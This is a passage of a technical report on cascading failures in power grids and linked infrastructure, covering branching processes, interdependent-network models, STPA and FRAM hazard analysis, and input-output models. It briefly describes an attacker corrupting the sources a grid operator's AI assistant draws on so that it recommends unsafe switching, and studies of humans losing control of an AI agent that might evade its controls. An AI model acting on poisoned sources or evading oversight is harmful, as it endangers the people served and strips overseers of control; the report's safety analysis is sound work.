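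Those combinations are only starting points, and a cascade may continue for many more steps. A complete tree needs a separate path for every possible sequence of failures, and even the ten regions have nearly ten million sequences. Historical records can't always show the order in which failures occurred. The utility that Dobson and colleagues studied logged outages to the nearest minute, and several lines often failed within the same minute.

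An analyst could still draw a small, correct tree for the simplified grid, with "all ten lost" at the end of a branch for three or more outages, but only after working out how the load moves. In the Polish grid, eight of the ten lines that appear most often in the dangerous pairs are also among the ten most frequent in the dangerous triples found, and those eight account for 44 per cent of the pairs. A few lines therefore deserve extra protection, but here too an analyst must first simulate the grid to find them.

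### The branching model

Engineers who don't need to know which line fails next can use a branching process, which tracks only the number of failures. Qi, Ju and Sun (2014), in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, explain it in terms of parents and children. Each outage in one generation independently produces a random number of outages in the next, and the cascade ends when a generation has none. The average number of children per outage is λ. Starting from one failure, the expected total is

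1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

as long as λ is below 1. At 1 or above the sum has no limit, and in a real grid a cascade could keep going until little was left to fail.

Because λ appears in the denominator, small changes in λ matter most when λ is already high. The table assumes that the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice when many parts could fail but each is unlikely to.

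| λ | Expected total failures | Chance that nothing follows the first failure | Chance of 100 or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% | 0.14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% |

As λ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the average number of failures grows fivefold, and the chance of 100 or more failures grows about a billionfold. Even at 0.9, two failures in five cause no others, so an operator could see many harmless outages in a row on a grid at risk of a large cascade.

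Dobson and colleagues measured λ from the times of 10,942 outages. They counted a new cascade after any gap of an hour or more, and a new generation after any gap of more than a minute. On average, each outage led to 0.28 others, so each initial outage grew to about 1.4 in total. The formula has to match the data on this, because λ was calculated from the same totals. Even so, cascading raised the share of events with more than five outages from 0.2 per cent at the start to 2.7 per cent by the end.

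λ averaged 0.28 but varied a lot between events. In 84 per cent of events, nothing followed the initial outages. If λ had been 0.28 throughout, with Poisson-distributed children, about 27 per cent of events would have spread beyond the initial outages, instead of 16 per cent. The spread was concentrated in a minority of events, and weather seems to be one reason, since λ was 0.55 in weather-related cascades and 0.13 in the others.

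That comparison needs some care because Dobson and colleagues labelled a cascade as weather-related if any of its outages had a weather cause, and a long cascade has more chances to include one. They also point out that their method counts any outage within an hour of the last as part of the same cascade. In a bad storm, lines that the wind brings down independently would look as if one outage had caused another, so 0.55 may partly measure correlation. Even so, a λ estimated mostly on calm days would be a poor guide when planning for storms.

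Qi and colleagues extend the model to several kinds of failure that can cause one another. Suppose each power failure causes an average of 0.5 more power failures and 0.3 communication failures, and each communication failure causes an average of 0.5 more communication failures and 0.3 power failures. An engineer who studied either network alone would find a λ of 0.5 and an expected total of 2 failures. In the combined system, each failure causes 0.8 others on average, and the expected total is 5. If the cross-effects rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the expected total would grow without limit, but an engineer studying one network alone would still calculate 2. In general, λ for the combined system is the largest eigenvalue of the table of averages. Qi and colleagues tested the method on simulated cascades in a standard 118-node grid, with line outages, lost load and isolated nodes as the three kinds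 of failure. They found that the grid was closer to the critical point when they counted the interactions. They suggest using the same method for power grids that interact with communication, gas, water or transport networks, but they did not test it on any.

### How large blackouts get

If λ is exactly 1, the branching model with Poisson children gives a probability close to 0.4 / n^1.5 for a total of n failures when n is large. This is a power law, in which probability falls as a fixed power of size. Blackout sizes in several countries follow power laws fairly closely. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) collects the exponents. They range from 1.3 to 2.0 for the energy that North American customers went without between 1984 and 1998. They are about 1.6 in New Zealand and Sweden, 1.7 in Norway and 1.8 in China. Seven years of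 European outages gave 1.7 for lost energy and 2.1 for lost power.

An exponent of 1.6 means that a blackout at least ten times as large is only about four times as rare. Each tenfold band of sizes adds about 2.5 times as much to the expected loss as the band below it, until the whole grid is out. At an exponent of 2, the bands add equal amounts. So for nearly all these exponents, rare giant blackouts contribute at least as much to the average loss as common small ones, and an average calculated from a few quiet decades can be far too low.

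Local networks show the same pattern. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) counts the outages in each event on the part of a grid that delivers power to customers. For large events, the counts form an approximately straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, which is characteristic of a power law. The paper uses the line's slope to measure resilience and notes that extending the line would also cover events larger than any recorded so far. This assumes that the trend continues beyond the available data.

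Heavy tails don't prove that cascades cause the largest blackouts, because storms vary enormously in size, and a few very large ones could produce many outages without any outage causing another. An exponent near 1.5 also doesn't show that grids operate at a λ of 1, since the one utility with a direct measurement had an average of 0.28. Whether cascades or storms explain the tails, an assessor who adds up separate chains has a problem, because the events that matter most are those in which many parts fail together.

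### Networks that need each other

The branching model has no map. Network models do, and the most influential one for linked infrastructure comes from Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. They took two networks with the same number of nodes, which they illustrated with the power stations and communication nodes involved in a large Italian blackout. Each node depends on one partner in the other network, and if either fails, so does the other. Their cascade runs as follows:

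1. A random share of the nodes in network A fails, along with their partners in network B.
2. Network A breaks into clusters. Only nodes in the largest cluster keep working, and the partners of the others fail.
3. Those losses break network B into clusters of its own, and again only the largest keeps working.
4. The damage passes back and forth until neither network breaks up further.

For networks whose nodes are linked at random, a short equation gives the outcome. Let k be the average number of links per node, p the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, and m the share still working at the end. Then

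one network alone: m = p × (1 − e^(−km))

two interdependent networks: m = p × (1 − e^(−km))²

The term in brackets is the chance that a node has a link to the working cluster. It is squared in the second equation because a node has to be connected in both networks. With four links per node, this gives:

| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working, one network | Still working, two networks |
|---|---|---|
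| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

The working part of a single network shrinks gradually as more nodes fail at the start, and reaches zero only when 75 per cent of them do. With two interdependent networks, the working part drops from 37 per cent of nodes to nothing when one more node in a hundred fails. Buldyrev and colleagues express the same result in terms of links. A single network holds together if its nodes average more than one link each, but two interdependent networks need an average of more than about 2.45. Well-connected hubs help hold a single network together, but they stop being an advantage in interdependent networks, because a hub may depend on a node in the other network that has only one or two links, and fail when that node is cut off.

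*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the work that followed, reports that the sudden collapse becomes a gradual decline if enough nodes can work without a partner, for example because they have batteries. Giving the batteries to the most connected nodes works best. In theory, though, any share of dependent nodes, however small, still makes the collapse abrupt if the networks are laid out on a map with only short links between neighbours and the partners are at random distances.

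### Do these models describe a real grid?

Power engineers object that grid failures don't spread like a contagion. When a line fails, the current redistributes over all the remaining routes according to Kirchhoff's laws, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. The equal shares in the ten-region example are unrealistic for the same reason.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how well a grid's shape predicts blackouts. They simulated removing up to ten nodes at a time from 40 areas of the eastern US grid. For each simulation, they measured how many generators the remaining nodes could still reach, which depends only on the network's shape. They compared this with the size of the blackout in a model that calculates power flows. The correlation between the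 two was 0.477 over all simulations and only 0.21 for random failures. Many disturbances that cut off less than 10 per cent of the connections to generators led to very large blackouts. The flow model's results also contradicted an earlier claim, from a shape-based model, that attacks on lightly used nodes do the most damage. Removing the ten busiest nodes blacked out 72 per cent of the load on average, compared with 5 per cent for the ten least busy.

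When Hines and colleagues averaged many simulations, the network's shape and the flow model agreed on some broad trends. But shape was a poor guide to individual cases, which an operator needs to know about when deciding which substations to defend. The flow model is also a simplification, so the test compares a crude model with a better one, not with real blackouts.

Researchers disagree about whether links between infrastructure networks do harm at all. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, modelled the Polish grid joined to a communication network and disabled 5 per cent of the nodes at random. In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, more links between the networks always made the failures worse. Korkali and colleagues then added power flows and let a control centre use the communication network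 to reduce supply or demand before overloaded lines disconnected. With these changes, more links made the grid safer, even when local power cuts could disable communication nodes. In the versions with power flows, more links did harm only if generators and loads shut down as soon as their communication node failed. Korkali and colleagues call that case unrealistic, because engineers design grids to avoid it.

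The 2020 review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* comes from the field that Korkali and colleagues criticise, but it accepts that the original model doesn't apply directly to a power grid and its control system, and that the Italian case was only an illustration. A piece of grid cut off from the rest can often keep working, and operators sometimes split a grid on purpose to stop a cascade, which is the opposite of what the model's rule about the largest cluster implies. The review still defends the central idea, arguing that links do reduce robustness when the failure of a communication node disables the power node, and that control system failures have often been crucial in real blackouts. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014) take a middle position in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*. They find that dependence in both directions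 can cause cascades, but that studying them properly requires the power-flow equations.

The two sides agree that links between networks are dangerous if one network can't work without the other, and useful if one helps the other but isn't essential to it. In the storm example, the danger therefore depends on what operators can do when the AI assistant goes offline. If they can reroute power without it, connecting more control rooms to it need not create a new path for cascades. But if software can't operate the lines without the assistant's instructions, the pessimistic model applies. Neither side modelled an assistant that stays online and gives wrong instructions, which is how the storm example began.

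### What AI adds

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 226 sources on advanced AI and the security of critical infrastructure for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. It describes four ways AI could change how failures spread.

Failures can spread through software coupling, in which programs link systems that have no physical connection. In an example from Thapa and colleagues that resembles the storm, a grid operator's AI assistant draws on manuals, maintenance records and suppliers' advice, and an attacker corrupts one of these sources. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. The action puts more strain on neighbouring systems, while other tools reuse the same bad information and delay the recovery. A step-by-step chain could represent these events up to the operator's decision, but the outcome after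 that depends on how much spare capacity the neighbouring systems have and which tools share the data.

AI may also spread failures at machine speed. Thapa and colleagues contrast this with physical failures, which take hours to spread and leave operators time to react. This overstates the difference for power grids, where relays already act within a minute. Speed matters more for decisions that people used to make, such as how to reroute power. If staff who have time to think stop half of all follow-on failures, a λ of 0.9 becomes 0.45, and the expected total number of failures falls from 10 to 1.8. Automation that leaves them no time would raise the total back to 10. But the simulations by Korkali and colleagues suggest that fast automatic control can also lower λ if its instructions are right.

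The review also counts shared models as a form of propagation. This report calls them a common cause, which contributes to a cascade mainly by causing several failures at the start.

Finally, protective systems can amplify a disturbance. In the ten-region grid, the lines can safely carry 130 units, but suppose a cautious AI protection system disconnects them at 120. Two outages push the flow to 125, so the system disconnects lines that could have safely carried it. Each disconnection protects one line but adds to the load on the others, which starts a cascade. With shared advice, the chance of losing every region rises from one storm in 142 to one in 38.

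Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on cascades between systems sparse, partly because they are hard to observe. Only 23 of their sources deal with how failures spread between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. They say that AI "plausibly" creates new links between systems. An assessor can therefore usefully ask whether the four mechanisms apply to a particular grid, but nobody yet has the measurements to estimate how much they would change λ.

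AI and infrastructure can also depend on each other. In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out that AI is becoming essential to running power grids, transport and communications, and that it needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications to work. They also expect AI to replace human workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in. Kolt and colleagues describe how an AI system could control the water supply that cools the data centres on which AI systems run.

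Buldyrev and colleagues gave each node one partner, but all the operators that use a hosted assistant share the same partner. Suppose the assistant for all ten regions runs in a data centre in one of them, and the data centre's backup power fails in one outage out of ten. A local power cut would then cut off all ten control rooms from the assistant during one storm in 1,000. Whether more outages followed would depend on whether the staff could still reroute power by themselves, and they may have had little practice at that since the assistant arrived.

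## Feedback and unsafe control: losses with no broken part

In the storms described so far, the trouble began with wrong advice or a damaged line. Ten assistants can also overload a line by giving advice that is sound for each region taken alone.

Suppose a storm has shut down power stations in all ten regions, which can import power over a single line from a neighbouring country. The line can carry 1,000 units, and the assistants aim for a flow of 900 to leave a margin. Every five minutes, each assistant reads the flow and recommends that its region change its imports by a quarter of the gap between that reading and 900. The line is carrying 800 units, so each assistant recommends importing 25 more. One region acting alone would raise the flow gradually towards 900, but all ten together add 250 units and overload the line. Each assistant then reads 1,050 and recommends a cut of 37.5 units,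 and the ten cuts reduce the flow to 675, well below the original 800.

| Minutes | Flow with one assistant | Flow with ten assistants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 800 |
| 5 | 825 | 1,050 |
| 10 | 844 | 675 |
| 15 | 858 | 1,238 |

In practice a relay would probably disconnect the line before the swings got this large, and the regions would lose all their imports at once.

This is a feedback loop, because the flow determines the advice and the advice determines the next flow. If n regions each correct a share c of the gap, then

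next gap = (1 − nc) × present gap

With one region and a c of 0.25, the gap shrinks by a quarter each round. With ten regions, 1 − nc is −1.5, so the gap changes sign and grows by half each round. The swings die out as long as nc is below 2, so up to seven regions could safely share this line. With eight, the flow would swing between 800 and 1,000 forever, and with nine or more, each swing would be larger than the last. Adding a region can therefore destabilise a line that has worked well for years, even though the new region's assistant is identical to the others.

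This case belongs in the row of the storm's original event tree where the advice is right, and that row contains no outage. Adding a second supplier would not help, because the equation depends only on the combined size of the regions' reactions, not on who built the assistants. Either of two simple changes would help. If the regions took turns, each acting on a fresh reading, the flow would reach 894 after all ten had acted and would never pass 900. If every assistant corrected a tenth of the gap instead of a quarter, the ten together would reach 900 in one step. The mistake is in the design of the whole arrangement, and no test of a single assistant would reveal it.

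### A loop between two grid operators

MISO and SPP, which run neighbouring grids in the central United States, have a milder version of this problem on lines that both of them load. When such a line reaches its limit, the operator in charge of it asks the other for relief, meaning a change in generation that takes power off the line. It also sends the price at which it is managing the congestion. The two exchange new figures every five minutes. The *OMS-RSC Seams Study* (2020), by MISO's independent market monitor, Potomac Economics, describes how the neighbour can provide so much relief that the line is no longer congested. The price then falls to zero, and the request with it, so the neighbour stops helping. The line fills up again and the price spikes.

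The study found oscillation in 1,665 of 46,058 coordinated intervals, or 3.6 per cent. It was worst on lines where the operator in charge had almost no means of its own to relieve the congestion. It was also common where the neighbour had most of the cheap, fast relief, as on some SPP lines that MISO's wind farms load heavily. A large, fast response corresponds to a large c in the formula. Potomac Economics lists the effects as higher costs and degraded reliability.

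The operators' remedy changes the feedback loop rather than the components. *Future M2M Enhancements* (2019), a set of slides by MISO and another neighbouring operator, PJM, describes software that keeps the neighbour's relief in place for a fixed period after the congestion ends and releases it gradually. On lines that the neighbour strongly affects, the neighbour can instead take over control of the physical flow. MISO and SPP used such software as needed from January 2018, before the year that Potomac Economics studied. Potomac Economics considers it an improvement but not a long-term solution.

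### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative to event chains is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that STAMP treats safety as keeping a system's behaviour within limits called safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a constraint, whether or not any part has broken. Component failures can also cause accidents, so STAMP includes event chains as a special case.

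The basic unit is a control loop. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, sends control actions to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller has a process model, its internal picture of the state of the process, and a control algorithm, which uses that picture to select an action. In people, the control algorithm consists of procedures and judgement.

Many accidents come from a process model that doesn't match reality. The software on the Mars Polar Lander had to shut off the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. The leg sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, which engineers expect, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The software registered a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a lander crash of this kind as a loop in which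 misleading feedback produces a wrong process model, which then produces an unsafe command.

In another of the handbook's cases, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the ferry's motion set off the devices. Nobody could drive the cars ashore, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The shared device was a common cause, as a faulty update would be, even though every device worked as designed.

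### An STPA of the assistant and the control room

STPA, the hazard analysis that Leveson built on STAMP, has four steps. An analyst could apply them to the ten regions as follows.

The analyst begins with the losses that the people concerned want to prevent, which here are power cuts to customers and damage to the line. The analyst then identifies the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. This is narrower than the usual meaning in AI risk assessment, where a model fault also counts. The hazard here is that the shared line carries more than 1,000 units, so the first constraint is that it must not carry more than that. A second constraint covers what must happen if it does, such as reducing the flow before the line sags into a tree. Wrong advice from the assistant is one possible cause of an overload, not a hazard. An analyst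 who started from it would be unlikely to consider cases in which the advice is right.

The second step is to draw the control structure, with each controller above the things it controls. In a drawing of one region, the assistant sends recommendations to the staff, the staff set the imports, and the reading from the line goes back up to both. The assistant counts as a controller even though the staff may refuse its advice, because STPA does not require that a control action be obeyed. Nothing looks wrong in this drawing, but a drawing of all ten regions shows ten control rooms acting on one line, with no arrows between them and no coordinator above them. Leveson and Thomas point out that parallel controllers can be useful when each has to act fast, but may make wrong assumptions about what the others are doing. The assistants' supplier also belongs in the drawing, above all ten assistants,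 since one update changes them all.

In the third step, the analyst checks whether each control action could lead to a hazard in any of four ways. The table shows these checks for a change in one region's imports.

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | Staff do not cut imports while the line is above its limit |
| Given when it should not be | Staff raise imports while other regions are raising theirs and the total will pass 1,000 units |
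| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff raise imports before the reading shows the changes that other regions have just made |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Staff go on cutting imports after the flow has fallen back to 900 |

Each unsafe control action must be listed with its context, because raising imports is dangerous only in some circumstances. Each action also yields a constraint, and the one from the second row is that staff must not raise imports unless the total for all ten regions will stay within 1,000 units. STPA considers the worst case, so the analyst keeps an action on the list even if a safeguard might prevent the loss.

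Leveson and Thomas state that the four categories are provably complete. That may be true, but the danger in the second row depends on the condition "while other regions are raising theirs", which none of the categories supplies. The analyst still has to think of it, though a drawing with ten control rooms and one line makes that much easier.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might occur or why a safe one might not take effect. In the second row, the reading is correct, but it shows only the present flow, not the imports that nine other control rooms are about to order. Each assistant's process model therefore includes spare capacity that other regions are about to use. The obvious remedy is to show every control room the others' planned imports.

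In another scenario, the cause is the control algorithm. Correcting a quarter of the gap was sound when few regions used the line but became unsafe as more joined, and Leveson and Thomas list this kind of gradual change among the standard causes. The algorithm can also be wrong from the start. Potomac Economics found that the operators' software requested relief averaging 3 per cent of a line's limit when the line was over that limit, and 5 or 10 per cent once the line was back at it. The software did what its designers had specified, but the larger request should have come first.

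In a third scenario, staff order a cut in time, but local power stations are slow to replace the imports. In a fourth, a supplier update makes all ten assistants misjudge ice on the lines. So the same analysis can cover both the loop and the shared fault from the earlier storms.

### FRAM: ordinary variation that adds up

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, is for cases in which the controls are sound and ordinary work still leads to a loss. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, describe how it works. The analyst divides the work into functions, which are activities such as checking the assistant's recommendation, and describes each by up to six aspects. For that check, they might be:

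- *Input*: the recommendation.
- *Output*: an approval or a rejection.
- *Precondition*: up-to-date readings on the screen.
- *Resource*: an engineer's attention.
- *Control*: the company's rules for checking advice.
- *Time*: the minutes left before an overloaded line sags into a tree.

Two functions are coupled if the output of one serves as, for example, an input, a resource or a control for the other. The analyst then asks what would happen if several functions were at the edge of their normal range at once. An outcome that arises from ordinary variations combining in this way is called resonance.

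Suppose the line will sag into a tree after 15 minutes. Updating the readings usually takes 2 minutes, getting a recommendation 2, checking it 4 and starting a local power station 4, for a total of 12. A 2-minute delay in any of these tasks would not seem unusual. One such delay brings the total to 14 minutes, which is still soon enough to save the line, but two bring it to 16, and the line is lost even though nobody has done anything unusual.

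If each task is slow in one storm out of ten, independently of the others, two or more are slow in about 5 per cent of storms. But a severe storm may well slow all of them together, since it brings more data to process and more alarms to answer. If so, two or more are slow in 10 per cent of storms. FRAM shows the analyst which tasks depend on one another, and therefore where an assumption of independence is likely to be wrong, but it doesn't produce these figures.

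### Applications to frontier AI

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried the method on a published outline of how an AI company might safely do its own research with an agent it doesn't fully trust. The analysis aimed to prevent theft of the company's research code. Mylius identified 18 hazards, concentrated on one, and traced four unsafe control actions to loss scenarios. The causes in these scenarios ranged from a software bug to commercial pressure that delayed a decision.

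Mylius acknowledges that the outline wasn't presented as exhaustive and that other systematic methods might have found the same causes, so the gaps in it don't show that STPA is better than another careful method. Mylius argues for STPA on the grounds that one model can include people, software and organisations, and that the analyst doesn't have to assume something has failed. Analysts can also trace each cause back to a loss, so they know what to revise when the system changes.

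Carlucci and colleagues studied a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, that uses an AI agent to write its own code. They feared that people could lose the ability to reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They set aside fault trees, event trees and bow-ties (a bow-tie is a fault tree and an event tree joined at a central event) for two reasons. These methods trace accidents to individual parts failing, so they miss dangers that come from interactions. The methods also assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. Carlucci and colleagues also rejected multiplying probabilities along a chain, because there is no established way to divide such a loss of control into steps and no catastrophic case has occurred.

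These reasons apply only partly to a power grid, where overloads usually have a trigger and there are long records of blackouts. The first reason is also slightly overstated. An analyst can write "all ten regions raise imports at once" in a fault tree, but someone looking for broken parts has no particular reason to think of it.

Carlucci and colleagues then applied three methods, and each gave a different kind of finding.

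| Method | What the analyst examines | Kind of finding |
|---|---|---|
| STECA | The written plan for the system | Responsibilities that nobody holds |
| STPA | The control structure | Valid actions that come too late to work |
| FRAM | Ordinary work | Working safeguards that weaken over time |

STECA, or Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, produced about 50 items. For example, the public documents name someone who can widen the use of an AI system but nobody who can narrow it. The companies may well have such a person, so the gap may exist only in the published record. STPA identified delays in procedures and feedback. FRAM produced four patterns, one of which combines slow accumulation with correlated failure. Over months, staff relax several controls for sensible reasons, but the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster and weariness with false alarms, act on all of them,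 so the controls weaken together. An analyst who treated the controls as independent would increasingly underestimate the risk.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows the patterns occur in a real company. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but they had only documents about how the work should be done. The method also assumes that people and machines are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an AI agent that deliberately evades its controls. It normally assumes that technology varies little, too, but they had to drop that assumption for AI agents.

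### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with fault trees, event trees and similar methods, STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They are the method's leading advocates, and for the evidence they refer readers to presentations at MIT workshops on STPA.

Other comparisons favour STPA, but less strongly. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security in autonomous maritime systems* summarises several, most of them from transport. Two studies of autonomous ships concluded that STPA covered the most important hazards. A study of automatic braking in cars found advantages and disadvantages in all four methods it tried, including STPA and FRAM. A study of mobile robots rated STPA above bow-ties but recommended using both.

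*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared STPA with FRAM and two other systems methods on an imaginary workplace, judging each against a benchmark analysis. STPA identified the largest share of the benchmark's risks and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. However, only one analyst applied each method, so the differences may have come from the analysts. The test also left out fault trees and event trees.

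Engineers have used STPA in the power industry too. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* lists a study of steam valve controls in a new nuclear reactor and a blind test in which EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, examined which methods could identify an accident involving a reactor's coolant injection system. Leveson and Thomas report that in some tests where the analysts didn't know about a past accident, only STPA found its cause. Outside the power industry, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Google judged in hindsight that finding them at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

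There is less agreement about cost. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes STPA as labour-intensive and argues that its cost, rather than a lack of value, limits its use. Language models could do some of the work, and the paper applies STPA to tools that use them this way. One hazard it found is the tool emailing a report with unresolved errors. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to draft and group loss scenarios, and they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. If analysts at many companies relied on the same model, their lists of hazards would probably share some gaps.

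### No probabilities, and a boundary to choose

*A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* applies STPA to a radiotherapy system and notes that the method is a hazard analysis, not a risk assessment. The team chose which scenarios to pursue by how much they interested the local department, a choice it describes as subjective. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings because estimates based on public documents would have given a false impression of precision.

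Leveson and Thomas defend the lack of probabilities by arguing that software and people do not fail at random the way worn parts do. This argument fits the import loop, which overloads the line every time ten regions are short of power and follow their assistants' advice. But the conditions that set off the loop have a frequency, which storm records could help estimate. An operator needs that estimate to choose between an expensive coordination system and more tree trimming, though not to decide on a cheap remedy such as showing planned imports on a screen.

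Results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures from the same documents and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which are supposed to make such judgements easy to inspect. Thomas proposes a more formal procedure for the last step in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Chains have much the same weakness, because someone has to choose which scenarios to model.

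The choice of boundary may matter more. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to include the parts that the system's designers can at least partly control. For a company that runs one region, those parts are its own control room and equipment, so the other nine regions count as environment. The company's analyst might still notice that the other regions' imports are dangerous, but could not make anyone responsible for total imports. A national regulator could draw the boundary around all ten regions.

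Mylius drew the system boundary around the AI company, as did Carlucci and colleagues. Carlucci and colleagues explain that a loss of human control over critical infrastructure is a loss to society, which they treat as a separate, higher-level system. This boundary keeps the analysis manageable, but neither study can then follow a failure from an AI company into a power grid. Control structures show who controls what, and they tend to omit purely physical relationships, such as how a fire would spread, whether two cables hang under the same bridge, or where power will flow when a line fails. STPA is therefore better suited to loops of decisions than to physical cascades.

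Finally, a loss scenario is a sequence of causes and effects. A storm leaves ten regions short of power, each region's assistant detects spare capacity on the line, the staff raise imports, and the line overloads. An analyst could put these steps in an event tree and estimate a probability for each. Touzet and colleagues list STPA alongside fault trees and event trees as a technique for building scenarios, which analysts then quantify.

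Using STPA, the analyst found this scenario by starting from a limit on the line and a missing link between control rooms. A search for faults would probably have missed it. But the scenario is arguably still a step-by-step chain, and it covers only one round of the loop. Whether the next swing is smaller or larger depends on how many regions there are and how strongly each reacts. Leveson and Thomas are clear that a control structure is not a model that anyone can run, so an STPA would list the same unsafe action for seven regions, where the swings die out, as for ten, where they grow.

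## Simulation and stress tests

To find out whether swings like those on the import line will die out or grow, an analyst has to calculate each round from the one before. A one-line formula was enough for that example, but larger systems need a simulation, in which the analyst describes how the parts affect one another and then computes what happens to the whole. In a stress test, the tester imposes a failure and studies how the system responds, without first estimating how likely the failure is.

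### A loop in two equations

The economist Wassily Leontief described an economy as a set of industries that buy one another's output. Haimes and Jiang adapted the idea to failing infrastructure in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures* (2001). In their inoperability input-output model, each system has an inoperability between 0 and 1, the share of its normal service that it fails to deliver. These shares satisfy

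x = Ax + c

where x lists the inoperability of every system, c lists the direct damage to each, and A is a table of weights for how much of one system's loss passes to another.

Suppose a storm directly costs the power grid 0.1 of its service. Power depends on telecoms with a weight of 0.4, because repair crews need phones, and telecoms depends on power with a weight of 0.5, because phone masts need electricity. Then

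power loss = 0.4 × telecoms loss + 0.1

telecoms loss = 0.5 × power loss

The solution is a loss of 0.125 for power and 0.0625 for telecoms. A one-way chain from power to telecoms gives only 0.1 and 0.05, because it omits how phone failures slow grid repairs. In the full model, the initial power loss of 0.1 causes a telecoms loss of 0.05, which adds 0.02 to the power loss, which adds 0.01 to the telecoms loss, and so on. Each power loss in this series is 0.4 × 0.5, or a fifth, of the one before, so power loses 0.1 / (1 − 0.2) in total. The chain is the same model with the weight of 0.4 set to zero.

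*Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) writes the model as a repeated step of this kind and gives the general solution, x = (I − A)⁻¹c, where c is the direct damage and I is the identity matrix. The losses converge only if they shrink with each pass around the loop. In this example, the chain underestimates the losses by a fifth, which an operator could tolerate. With weights of 0.8 and 0.9, the true losses would be 0.357 and 0.321, more than three times the chain's estimates of 0.1 and 0.09.

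The model is mathematically linear, so doubling the direct damage to 0.2 doubles both losses. But its causes run in a circle rather than a chain, so the complaint that chains are "linear" because they leave out feedback does not apply to it. The complaint about proportionality still applies, because a direct loss of 0.9 would give a power loss of 1.125, which is more than all the power there is. Fixed weights also cannot represent a grid that survives two regional outages and collapses at the third.

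*Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025) relaxes this by letting each weight change with the size of the loss. Suppose phone companies can refuel their backup generators as long as the power loss stays below 0.2, and that above this level the weight of power on telecoms jumps from 0.5 to 0.9. A direct power loss of 0.1 still causes a telecom loss of 0.0625, but doubling the direct loss to 0.2 raises the telecom loss to 0.281, four and a half times as much.

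The model can also help in choosing where to take a loss. *Risk Management for Leontief‐Based Interdependent Systems* (Jiang and Haimes, 2004) shows that deliberately distributing the initial loss can greatly reduce the losses that follow. In the two-system example with its original weights, moving the direct loss of 0.1 from power to telecoms would reduce the combined loss only slightly, from 0.1875 to 0.175.

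### Weights that come from sales figures

The weights of 0.4 and 0.5 are invented. For real economies, analysts usually take such weights from national accounts. The University of Virginia's *The Interdependence of Infrastructures has Big Implications* describes how Haimes's team used US Department of Commerce data to study events such as the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States.

This makes the model easy to fill in, but it changes what the weights mean. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods*, a study of the economic cost of power cuts, gives the usual conversion. Written out for one pair of industries, the weight of industry j on industry i is

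aᵢⱼ × (output of j) / (output of i)

where aᵢⱼ is the value of i's product that j needs for each dollar of its own output. The result is the share of i's output that j buys. If phone companies buy 2 per cent of all electricity, the weight of telecoms on power is 0.02, and a complete telecoms shutdown costs the power industry 2 per cent of its sales. That is a reasonable estimate of lost business, but it has nothing to do with whether a control room can manage without phones. By the same logic, the failure of an AI supplier would enter the model as a fall in the electricity its data centres buy, and the ten control rooms that had lost their assistant would not appear at all.

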